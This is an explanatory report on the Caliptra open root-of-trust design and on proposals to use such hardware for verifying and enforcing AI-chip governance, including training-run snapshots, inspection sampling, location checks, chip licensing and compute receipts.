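# Caliptra and open roots of trust in proposals for governing AI chips

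## What is a silicon root of trust, and what does Caliptra do?

A silicon root of trust is a small block inside a chip that the chip's other security checks depend on, so people have to assume the block works correctly. It holds a secret unique to that chip, starts before nearly everything else, and records the firmware (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware) that loads afterwards. Caliptra is an open design for such a block, so anyone may read its circuit description or build it into a product. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 for data-center chips.

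Caliptra's founders intended it for cloud security. Since 2023, AI governance researchers have proposed using roots of trust to verify or limit how people use AI chips, and some of them name Caliptra. AI chips here are the data-center accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, that train and run large AI models.

Someone who rents a server or inspects one over a network can't physically examine the chip and has to rely on the messages they receive. A message such as "accelerator 4071, firmware version 9" is trivial to fake, because a different chip can send it, and so can the right chip running altered firmware. Asking the operating system doesn't help either, since whoever controls the firmware underneath it can change the answer.

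### The basic tools

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a number computed from some data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that data. A certificate is a signed statement identifying the owner of a public key.

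In firmware signing, the manufacturer signs each firmware image, and the chip checks the signature before running it. In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece of firmware before running it and stores the hash, called a measurement. In attestation, the chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running, and someone elsewhere can check that statement.

Governance proposals also rely on some related technologies. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes it as isolated even from the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. Tamper-evident hardware is built so that physical interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Tamper-responsive hardware detects the interference and reacts, for example by erasing its keys. Microsoft's Azure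 Integrated HSM, a key-storage chip, is tamper-responsive. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, lists intrusion and tamper detection among its features, and Microsoft designed it to a US federal standard that calls for automatic key erasure.

### One start-up, step by step

The version 2.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes how Caliptra starts up. At the factory, the manufacturer first burns a random value, the seed of the unique device secret, into the chip's fuses, which are memory cells that can be written only once. The fuses hold the value in scrambled form, and only the Caliptra hardware has the key to unscramble it. From the secret, Caliptra derives a key pair that serves as the chip's birth identity. The private key never leaves the Caliptra block, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key.

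When the power comes on, Caliptra is among the first controllers on the chip to start. Its hardware unscrambles the secret, uses it to derive the identity key, and wipes it. Boot code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture, controls this stage. The boot code then derives a second identity key, mixing in up to two 16-byte random values that the chip's owner can burn in on delivery. The second key is a hedge against supply-chain theft, since a thief who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot compute it.

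Next comes Caliptra's own firmware, in two stages. The boot code checks the signatures on it, hashes the first stage, and mixes the hash into a new secret. The first stage does the same for the second. In outline:

- secret 1 = HMAC(secret 0, hash of first-stage firmware + security state)
- secret 2 = mix(secret 1, hash of second-stage firmware)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret with data so that nobody can recover the secret from the result. The "security state" includes whether the chip's debugging port is open. Each new secret yields a new key pair, and each stage's key signs a certificate for the next stage's key that contains the relevant hash. This scheme is DICE, a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. It makes the keys depend on both the chip and the firmware, so changing either one changes the keys.

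Each piece of firmware in the rest of the chip then hashes the next one and stores the measurement in Caliptra before running it. The boot code can hold eight of these measurements before Caliptra's main firmware is running. If the chip needs to store more than eight in that time, it must turn attestation off until the next cold reset.

Caliptra has 32 registers of 384 bits each for measurements. Some hold the current state. Others are cumulative, and firmware can add to them but not rewrite them:

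new value = hash(old value + new measurement)

Cumulative registers matter because Caliptra can update its firmware without restarting. Suppose version B has a security hole. One device went from A to B to C, another went straight from A to C, and both now run C. A snapshot would be the same for both devices, but their cumulative registers differ. A verifier can replay the log of updates, recompute the value and see which device ran B.

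Finally, the verifier sends a fresh random number (a nonce), and Caliptra signs it with a key at the end of the certificate chain. The reply contains the signed number, the certificates and the log. The verifier works down the chain, checking that the device is genuine, that the hashes of its first-stage and second-stage firmware are on the list of known-good hashes, and that the log agrees with the register. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an earlier reply from when the device would have passed these checks.

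If someone changes one byte in the accelerator's main firmware, the stage before it computes a different hash and deposits that. The last certificate in the chain then carries the new hash, and the signing key changes too, because Caliptra derives it from the deposited measurements. The verifier finds that the hash is not on its list. The operator can't reuse an earlier valid reply, because it answers a different random number, and can't get Caliptra to sign with the old key, because that key is available only while the measurements match the ones it was derived from.

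This works only if the verifier already has a list of good hashes, because it can't tell from a hash what unfamiliar firmware does. The chain also depends on each stage reporting the next one correctly. An attacker who exploits a bug in approved firmware after it has loaded leaves its hash unchanged.

### Measuring is not enforcing

In the example above, Caliptra only recorded the altered firmware, which still ran. Enforcement would require the chip itself to stop. Instead, any consequence came from the party reading the record, who might withhold an encryption key or take the server out of service.

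Caliptra checks its own firmware at boot. The boot fails if the firmware lacks a valid signature from the manufacturer or, if the fuses are set to require one, from the owner. It also fails if the firmware's version number is lower than a counter in the fuses, which blocks a return to old, vulnerable releases (manufacturers can turn this check off). For everything else on the chip, the basic block, known as the Caliptra core, provides identity and measurement, and the chip's other boot code determines what may run.

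Version 2.0 introduced a fuller "subsystem", which adds a second microcontroller for the manufacturer's own firmware. Caliptra authorizes each piece of firmware before the chip uses it. The subsystem also handles secure updates and recovery from corrupted firmware. The designers had left both out of the core because they reasoned that a physical attacker could trivially defeat them wherever they were implemented. Version 2.0 added signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, and version 2.1 added a key-exchange method meant to do the same. Version 2.1 also manages the keys of self-encrypting storage drives, using a design that Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

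The whole subsystem is small. *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025), lists 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. The specification gives an expected area of less than a square millimeter on a large chip.

The distinction between measuring and enforcing matters for governance because they depend on different people outside the chip. A measurement is useful only to someone who knows what to look for, while enforcing a rule requires a signature the chip accepts. In Caliptra, those signatures come from the manufacturer and the owner.

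### Who runs the project

The four founders presented Caliptra in October 2022 through the Open Compute Project, a group in which data-center operators and suppliers share hardware designs. Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* gave the reason that roots of trust differed from chip to chip, with separate parts on the motherboard filling the gaps. Microsoft's Russinovich said the aim was cryptographic proof of the hardware protections around confidential workloads. That December, the project joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation body for open hardware (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Version 1.0 followed in early 2024 and version 2.0 in April 2025. The alliance announced the 2.1 hardware design in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and by August 2026 it was advertising conference talks on version 2.2 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

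Anyone can contribute code after signing a license agreement. But according to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slide deck *Caliptra*, only the four founding companies sit on the technical committee, which settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. This report later discusses Caliptra's threat model and whether outside audits and published designs are enough to earn a rival's trust.

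OpenTitan is the other well-known open root of trust, and people sometimes confuse it with Caliptra. The British organization lowRISC leads it with a coalition that includes Google, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) announced the first commercial OpenTitan chips in February 2024. The two differ mainly in where they sit. Google (2024) describes using OpenTitan in its Titan chips, which are separate parts between a server's boot memory and its main processors, and Caliptra inside the processors themselves. An attacker with a soldering iron can reach the wires leading to a separate chip. Getting between Caliptra and the accelerator around it is much harder, so Caliptra is better suited to identifying an individual GPU. The projects aren't really rivals, and lowRISC is helping to test Caliptra 2.2.

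### Which AI chips contain it?

It is hard to tell which chips contain Caliptra, because these sources mostly describe predictions and plans. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that the technology would be in "Every chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD, and Nvidia". Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (2024) expected the first chips on the market in 2026. In that article, Andrés Lagar-Cavilla of Google said the company was putting Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to get it into theirs, including GPUs. *Microsoft Azure Security*, a set of personal notes by ksayid, reports second-hand that Microsoft plans to use Caliptra in its own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, and has called it a "committed intercept" for them.

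The chip company Axiado says it has integrated Caliptra into its TCU, but that chip protects a server platform and does no AI training. Microsoft's October 2025 post mentions "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chips.

Among AI accelerators, Google's TPUs seem most likely to use Caliptra. Google's 2024 security document describes Caliptra as protecting firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", and Google (2025) lists an integrated root of trust among the features of Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. Together, these sources don't establish that Ironwood's root of trust is Caliptra, because the 2024 document names no specific chip model and Google wrote it well before the date when Dark Reading expected any Caliptra chip to appear.

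The evidence for AMD is weaker. AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series of GPUs in July with secure boot and "hardware-based protections" but did not mention Caliptra. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* says one of those GPUs has a silicon root of trust, but AMD and other chipmakers have their own designs, so it may not be Caliptra. There also seems to be no public confirmation that Caliptra is in NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA (2026) declared to be in full production in March, or in the accelerator in Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement.

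As of about September 2026, none of the four founders appears to have publicly named a shipping or announced AI chip that contains Caliptra. Launch material seldom describes security circuitry, so some of their chips may well contain it. But a governance proposal that assumes Caliptra is already in the chips relies on something outsiders can't yet confirm.

### What attestation leaves out

Even if a chip is known to contain Caliptra, the block can attest only the chip's identity and boot state. The specification describes Caliptra's services as "useful to power on a system or start a task", and it does not require the block to handle the data flowing through the chip at full speed. Caliptra has no counter for the computation an accelerator performs, and it cannot distinguish a training run from other jobs or report a location. Ten thousand accelerators with approved firmware would produce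 the same boot measurements whether they were training a banned model or sitting idle, and whether they were in the declared building or in another country.

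## How would a root of trust help an inspector check AI training runs?

Boot measurements don't show what a chip computed, so an inspector needs other evidence of its work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later compare the fingerprints with the developer's records. The root of trust would only authenticate the firmware that takes the fingerprints.

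Shavit calls the party that trains models the Prover and the party that checks them the Verifier. They could be a company and its government, or two states with a treaty. The Prover is willing to break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and government hackers may help it. The rules might cap a model's training compute, ban certain training data such as code for cyberattacks, or limit benchmark scores. The Prover can always refuse to cooperate, but refusing would suggest guilt, as it would in a financial audit.

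### Snapshots on the chip

A large model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one on each chip. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the shard to storage that the Prover controls, and hashes it. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server the Verifier trusts, and waits for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each interruption. Later, the Verifier can demand the shard behind any hash and hash it again to confirm that it's the original.

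All of this fails if the Prover can replace the firmware. The chip therefore has to reject unsigned firmware, and the chipmaker has to sign only versions that do the logging. Older versions without logging may still carry valid signatures, so the chip also needs rollback protection, which Caliptra has for its own firmware. A Prover might also run the old firmware for months and update it the day before an inspection. To prevent that, the chip may have to attest at an earlier date that it has already updated. The chip signs any logs it sends out with its private key, so an attacker who steals the key can fake them.

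Shavit describes these features as standard parts of a hardware security module. The logger must also be able to interrupt the accelerator, read its memory and use its processor for the hashing. Caliptra doesn't provide those abilities, so a chipmaker that had built Caliptra into its accelerator would still have to write the logger. The logger also has to find the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of memory. It could record which regions the Prover says hold the weights, along with the compiled code, for someone to check afterwards. A more invasive option is to run only code signed by a server that the Verifier trusts.

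*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as "Medium" and puts such logging one to five years away. It adds that logging is probably worth attempting even on existing chips.

### Checking the training transcript

A hashed shard doesn't show whether anyone broke a rule, so the Prover also has to keep a transcript of each training run, containing the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and periodic checkpoints of the full weights. Because the settings and data almost completely determine the shard, it should be very hard to invent a different training history that produces the same one.

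The Verifier could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original, and small hardware differences would make the two runs drift apart. Shavit instead adapts Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model:

1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of the transcript, keeping the contents secret.
2. The Verifier picks some pairs of checkpoints that are *k* training steps apart.
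3. The Prover loads the real data and checkpoints onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster trains from the first checkpoint for *k* steps and tests whether the result is within a small distance of the second. It can compare the result with a chip's logged shard in the same way.
5. If the transcript passes, the cluster tests it against the agreed rules and reports the result.

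Researchers have already found ways to fool the original Proof-of-Learning checks, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger cheat. In Proof-of-Learning, the forger is trying to claim a model that someone else trained. In Shavit's version, the forger ran the real training, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A protocol for it is "J-efficient" if checking takes at most time J, and "F-hard" if producing a forgery that is likely to pass takes at least time F. Shavit offers no protocol with a proven F and leaves finding one to future work.

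It suggests some partial defenses. The Prover could be required to generate its starting weights from a short seed, which would stop it from presenting one long run as several short ones. The Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. The Prover could also commit to its data and settings by having the chip log a hash of them before training starts, when nobody can know which weights a snapshot will capture. But it isn't obvious how to do this for online reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. Developers do much more of this kind of training now than in 2023.

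Later work has added tools without solving the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists re-running segments of training, and also testing whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it supposedly just saw. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors still use Proof-of-Training-Transcript protocols to analyze logs from sampled chips.

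Other researchers are trying to replace re-running with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else. Shavit rejected these in 2023 because they were too slow for models with billions of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes them for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and requires the trainer to commit to the data in advance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of full training as prototypes and says training is "orders of magnitude more complex" to prove than inference (running a finished model). One system it covers, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, but decision trees are far smaller than language models. For frontier training runs, re-running segments on a trusted cluster still looks more practical.

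### A register of chip owners

A Prover could follow every rule on its declared chips and do the forbidden training on undeclared ones. Shavit therefore wants an international consortium to keep a register of who owns each AI chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the size used for efficient training chips. The consortium could count the chips at those plants and follow them through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses.

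A register of AI chips would have been easier to start in 2023. One started today would be missing a large number of chips already smuggled into China. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, a 2022 AI chip. In a single cluster kept fully busy, 660,000 H100-equivalents could match the largest known training run in about nine days, although nobody could do quite that in practice.

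### How many chips must someone inspect?

Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips in person. Chips could report their logs over the network, and Shavit thinks this might deter most Provers, but the Prover owns the chips and has unlimited physical access to them, which is enough for a capable attacker to defeat attestation and firmware signing. Shavit argues that in-person inspection would catch most physical attacks because they leave damage that is very hard to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A Prover who doesn't want inspectors in its data center can send the servers to a neutral site.

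The inspector only needs to find one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run, or one that somebody has tampered with. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the sample size:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] · (T_m / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the size of a "large" training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit of training compute.
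- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days.

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term with e is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives the chance that one inspection succeeds. The rest of the formula gives the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all fail to 1 − p.

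Chinchilla-280B is a projected training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A Prover with 100,000 H100s, each doing about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, would need at least 314 of them, or 0.314% of its stock, to finish the run in a year. With f = 0.1 and T_m = 30, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so inspecting one chip from the stock has about a 0.298% chance of catching the run. For p = 0.9 and T = 365, the Verifier needs about 63 inspections every 30 days, or 771 a year. (The caption of the paper's table says T = 30, but its numbers match T = 365 and T_m = 30.) Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A run the size of GPT-3 would take about 24,300 inspections a year, equal to nearly a quarter of the stock.

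The formula only guarantees catching runs of at least 2H operations, because a snapshot from the first H doesn't prove a violation. To catch runs of size H, the Verifier has to halve the H in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. Shavit calculates that a Prover who spreads the run over a longer time with fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, since each chip then faces more rounds of sampling.

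Shavit assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run the size of Chinchilla-280B would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

More recent figures exist for both inputs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. The last three rows below are this report's calculations, using those figures and Shavit's other values.

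| Scenario | H (FLOP) | Chip stock | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's worldwide estimate | 9.9 × 10^24 | 10 million chips, each 3 × H100 | 232,000 | 232 |
| Same H, 2025 stock | 9.9 × 10^24 | 20 million H100-equivalents | 154,000 | 154 |
| H set to Grok 4's compute | 5 × 10^26 | 20 million H100-equivalents | 3,056 | 3 |
| H set to half of Grok 4's compute | 2.5 × 10^26 | 20 million H100-equivalents | 6,112 | 6 |

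The last row is for catching a run as large as Grok 4. These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, and the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Larger undisclosed runs may also exist, though they would be easier to catch. The least certain input is probably the assumption that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day. That pace seems fine for reading serial numbers and hashes, but fast for finding tampering by a state's best engineers. Even if each inspection took ten times as long, 60 inspectors could cover the frontier, so a shortage of inspectors is unlikely to make the scheme fail.

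### The case for an open root of trust

Inspectors also need to know that the logging hardware worked properly when it left the factory. Section 6.2 of Shavit's paper lists three priorities: an ID that nobody can change, a reliable way to boot only signed firmware, and roots of trust that don't leak their keys through side channels, such as timing. Shavit then considers supply-chain attacks, in which a Prover secretly disables or fakes the logging before the chip is installed. The paper doesn't cover how to prevent these attacks completely, but Shavit recommends open-source roots of trust as "one particularly useful step". Verifiers who distrust the chip's designer could then examine the design for back doors.

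Shavit names OpenTitan as an example of such a root of trust, and says that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to integrate Caliptra. Shavit doesn't discuss Caliptra further in the paper or assess whether it could support the logging scheme.

An open root of trust also wouldn't stop the chipmaker from colluding with the Prover, a possibility Shavit raises in a footnote. The chipmaker writes and signs the logging firmware. If it added a back door that switched the logging off, a root of trust that was working correctly would still accept the signature and report the expected hash. The Verifier would also have to examine the logging firmware, which isn't part of Caliptra.

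### Chips the scheme doesn't cover

People also use AI chips for work such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt from logging. The guarantee then covers only the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor. This is a serious limitation because a cheating Prover would train on the exempt chips.

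*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", a possible way to rule out hidden training runs. The data center's owner produces verified receipts for everything its chips did, including non-AI work, and shows that the receipts add up to the data center's full capacity, leaving none for a hidden run. The hardware must support trustworthy receipts for every job, which is much more demanding than providing an occasional snapshot.

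Record-keeping is a burden even for honest owners. An inspector can't tell from one shard whether a run was large or small, so Provers need transcripts for every run that a sampled chip took part in. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so much of the record-keeping would fall on companies far from the frontier.

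Older chips are also a problem. Shavit notes that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are a little more hopeful about hardware mechanisms in general. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, they point out that some may need only new firmware or drivers if the chip already has features such as secure boot. If a chip can't attest its firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching it to a host processor that can.

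### Training spread over many sites

A frontier training run can be spread across several sites, though in 2023 it was natural to picture one in a single building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading it out. In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors supply the chips and nobody is in overall charge, as with the model INTELLECT-1.

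Distributed training weakens Shavit's scheme only slightly. The formula depends on the number of chips, wherever they are, and the paper says the framework still applies to a run split across data centers if they all use high-end chips. A single organization can also still produce the transcript.

Splitting a run among several owners is more of a problem. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 H100s, share the Chinchilla-280B run equally. A Verifier who audits only one of them needs about 7,700 inspections a year instead of 771, because only a tenth as many of that company's chips are used in the run. Shavit proposes monitoring all the owners as if they were one, which takes the same 7,700 inspections spread over all ten.

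Decentralized training is even harder to check because no single party may have the whole transcript, and some contributors may use unregistered consumer chips. As a fallback, Shavit proposes looking for the data centers that house unregistered chips, but small, scattered sites are harder to spot than a single enormous one. Verifiers would probably also need evidence from outside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites game-theoretic modeling by the research organization RAND, which recommends combining compute-based detection with other measures, such as requiring sellers to verify their customers' identities.

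## How would a root of trust be used to license chips and enforce rules on them?

Shavit's snapshots would let an inspector find a violation after it happened. Other proposals would make the chip stop working if its owner broke a rule or couldn't show that they were following it. Some need little more than a secret key on the chip. The most ambitious would add a second processor that checks everything entering and leaving an AI chip.

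### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification asks the least of the hardware. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

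Suppose an American company has sold chips to a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server that times their replies is across the strait in Singapore. A reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km of the server. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,200 km from Singapore at the nearest point. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, and about 26 through optical fiber, where light is about a third slower.

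A smuggler can't make a distant chip look closer by adding delays. But an honest owner with a congested network can fail the test, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip. Signing also takes time, and every extra 5 milliseconds adds 750 km to the distance limit. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, because they could put the key in a cheap computer near the server and send the chip anywhere.

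Honest owners might welcome the test because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, it would give them evidence that their chips haven't gone to restricted buyers, which could make export rules less burdensome. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a stricter version, in which a chip stops working unless it can verify that it is near a trusted landmark. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar lock, delivered as a firmware update, but as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls.

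The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes location checks among the features governments could require before export. A US Senate bill from May 2025 does too, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In April 2026, however, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals as "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

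### A license to operate

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from using it. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes putting a security module in every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. Some chips would also need an operating license, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

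The update requirement may matter as much as the license. When researchers find a security flaw in a chip's firmware, an owner who wants to exploit it could refuse to install the patch, but under CNAS's design the chip would then stop working. The license is meant for other cases, such as an owner who bought chips in breach of an export agreement or who refuses a legally required check on how they use the chips.

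CNAS found that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sold chips with many of the necessary features. Apple, for example, uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones. But companies don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, so CNAS recommended introducing the mechanism in stages:

1. A firmware update adds an early form of the license to chips already bound for places where smuggling is likely.
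2. Chipmakers make the devices tamper-evident, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.
3. Later generations of chips move toward being tamper-proof, so that inspections matter less.

CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years. If they had started when the report came out, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. As an incentive, CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise firms access to export markets if they built the features.

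### How a chip would check its license

Ten days after the CNAS report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a working paper on two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the aim was to exempt some chips from export controls. One mechanism, offline licensing, uses a small signed file as the license. The file can reach the chip by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.

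Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the idea into a simple design. In Petrie's example, a license allows one particular chip to run for 10^15 clock cycles. At 2 billion cycles a second, that lasts just under six days. The chip works as follows:

1. When it starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks for a license in its memory.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is valid. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the chipmaker's signature on the firmware protects the key from alteration.
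3. If the license passes, the chip records its number and adds the cycles to a meter. If not, the chip does no computation.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

If a chip records used licenses in memory that its owner can rewrite, the owner can reuse one license forever. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. If each license used one fuse and lasted six days, 100 fuses would run out after 600 days. For the fuses to last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to cut someone off might have to wait that long. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and run only after the regulator has signed that number. The chip then wouldn't need to keep a record of old licenses,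 but the owner would need a new signature after every restart.

Owners could also stockpile licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes giving a chip more licenses only after an attestation that it has used its old ones. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue licenses at will, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

Petrie thought a robust firmware version might take six months to develop and could reach chips, including some already sold, within a year. NVIDIA's documentation implied that the H100 had the essential features, but didn't show how much secure memory was free. CNAS's estimate was longer, but the two are compatible because Petrie was willing to start with a version that physical attacks could defeat.

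A license of this kind switches the whole chip on or off and contains no information about what the chip is computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe variants that count operations or memory transfers, or that slow the chip down instead of stopping it, but these also don't distinguish a dangerous training run from a weather forecast. The regulator has to learn about violations some other way, for example from an inspector who finds that chips are missing.

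### Limiting how many chips can work together

RAND's other mechanism, the "fixed set", restricts which chips can exchange data quickly. Frontier training needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a few others is of little use for this training.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches a scheme in which each chip communicates with others only at very low bandwidth by default. An owner who wants a small cluster submits a list of its members. The chips confirm that they all have the same list and that their combined speed is below a threshold, then open fast connections within the group. Traffic to the outside stays slow, except for data such as backups that only the same cluster can decrypt.

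At the speed Shavit assumed, a cluster limited to 256 H100s could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take over 12 years. The owner could run many such clusters and pass results between them over the slow connections. How much this would help depends on the training method, and researchers are developing methods that need less communication. Petrie and colleagues recommend a cautious threshold for this reason and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

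The rule is attractive partly because it is simple. Nobody has to check what a small cluster is doing, and a university with 50 chips could ignore the rest of the system.

### A second processor that checks the first

The fixed set comes from RAND, but Petrie and colleagues wanted it mainly as a fallback within a much larger design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The idea for flexHEG began with David "davidad" Dalrymple, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part report on it that appeared in 2025. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a tamper-responsive enclosure with a secure processor, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), Part II of the report, calls the "guarantee processor".

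The secure processor works through an interlock, a component on the path that carries data and instructions into and out of the AI chip. The interlock can read this traffic and block it. People who distrust the AI chip can therefore check what goes in and out without needing to understand its internals.

The interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favor putting the secure processor in the network interface controller, which handles the traffic to the wider network. Data-center operators can already replace this controller with another company's. From there the secure processor could also read the AI chip's memory, although a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake what it reads.

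The secure processor would also need considerable computing power of its own, so that it could redo random portions of the work the AI chip reported and check that the answers match. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, although less might be enough.

### Receipts for computation

Suppose the rule is a cap on training compute. Each secure processor keeps count of its own chip's operations, but a model's total is spread over thousands of chips that pass partial results back and forth. Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a "receipt" to each result. The 2025 report gives a procedure:

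1. Each chip starts with its memory wiped, a new session ID and a count of zero.
2. Whenever it sends data, it attaches its log, which lists every chip that could have contributed to the data and that chip's count.
3. The receiver adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. The sum of the counts in the log is the compute that could have influenced the result.

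Logging each chip's operations in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips is only about 30 megabytes.

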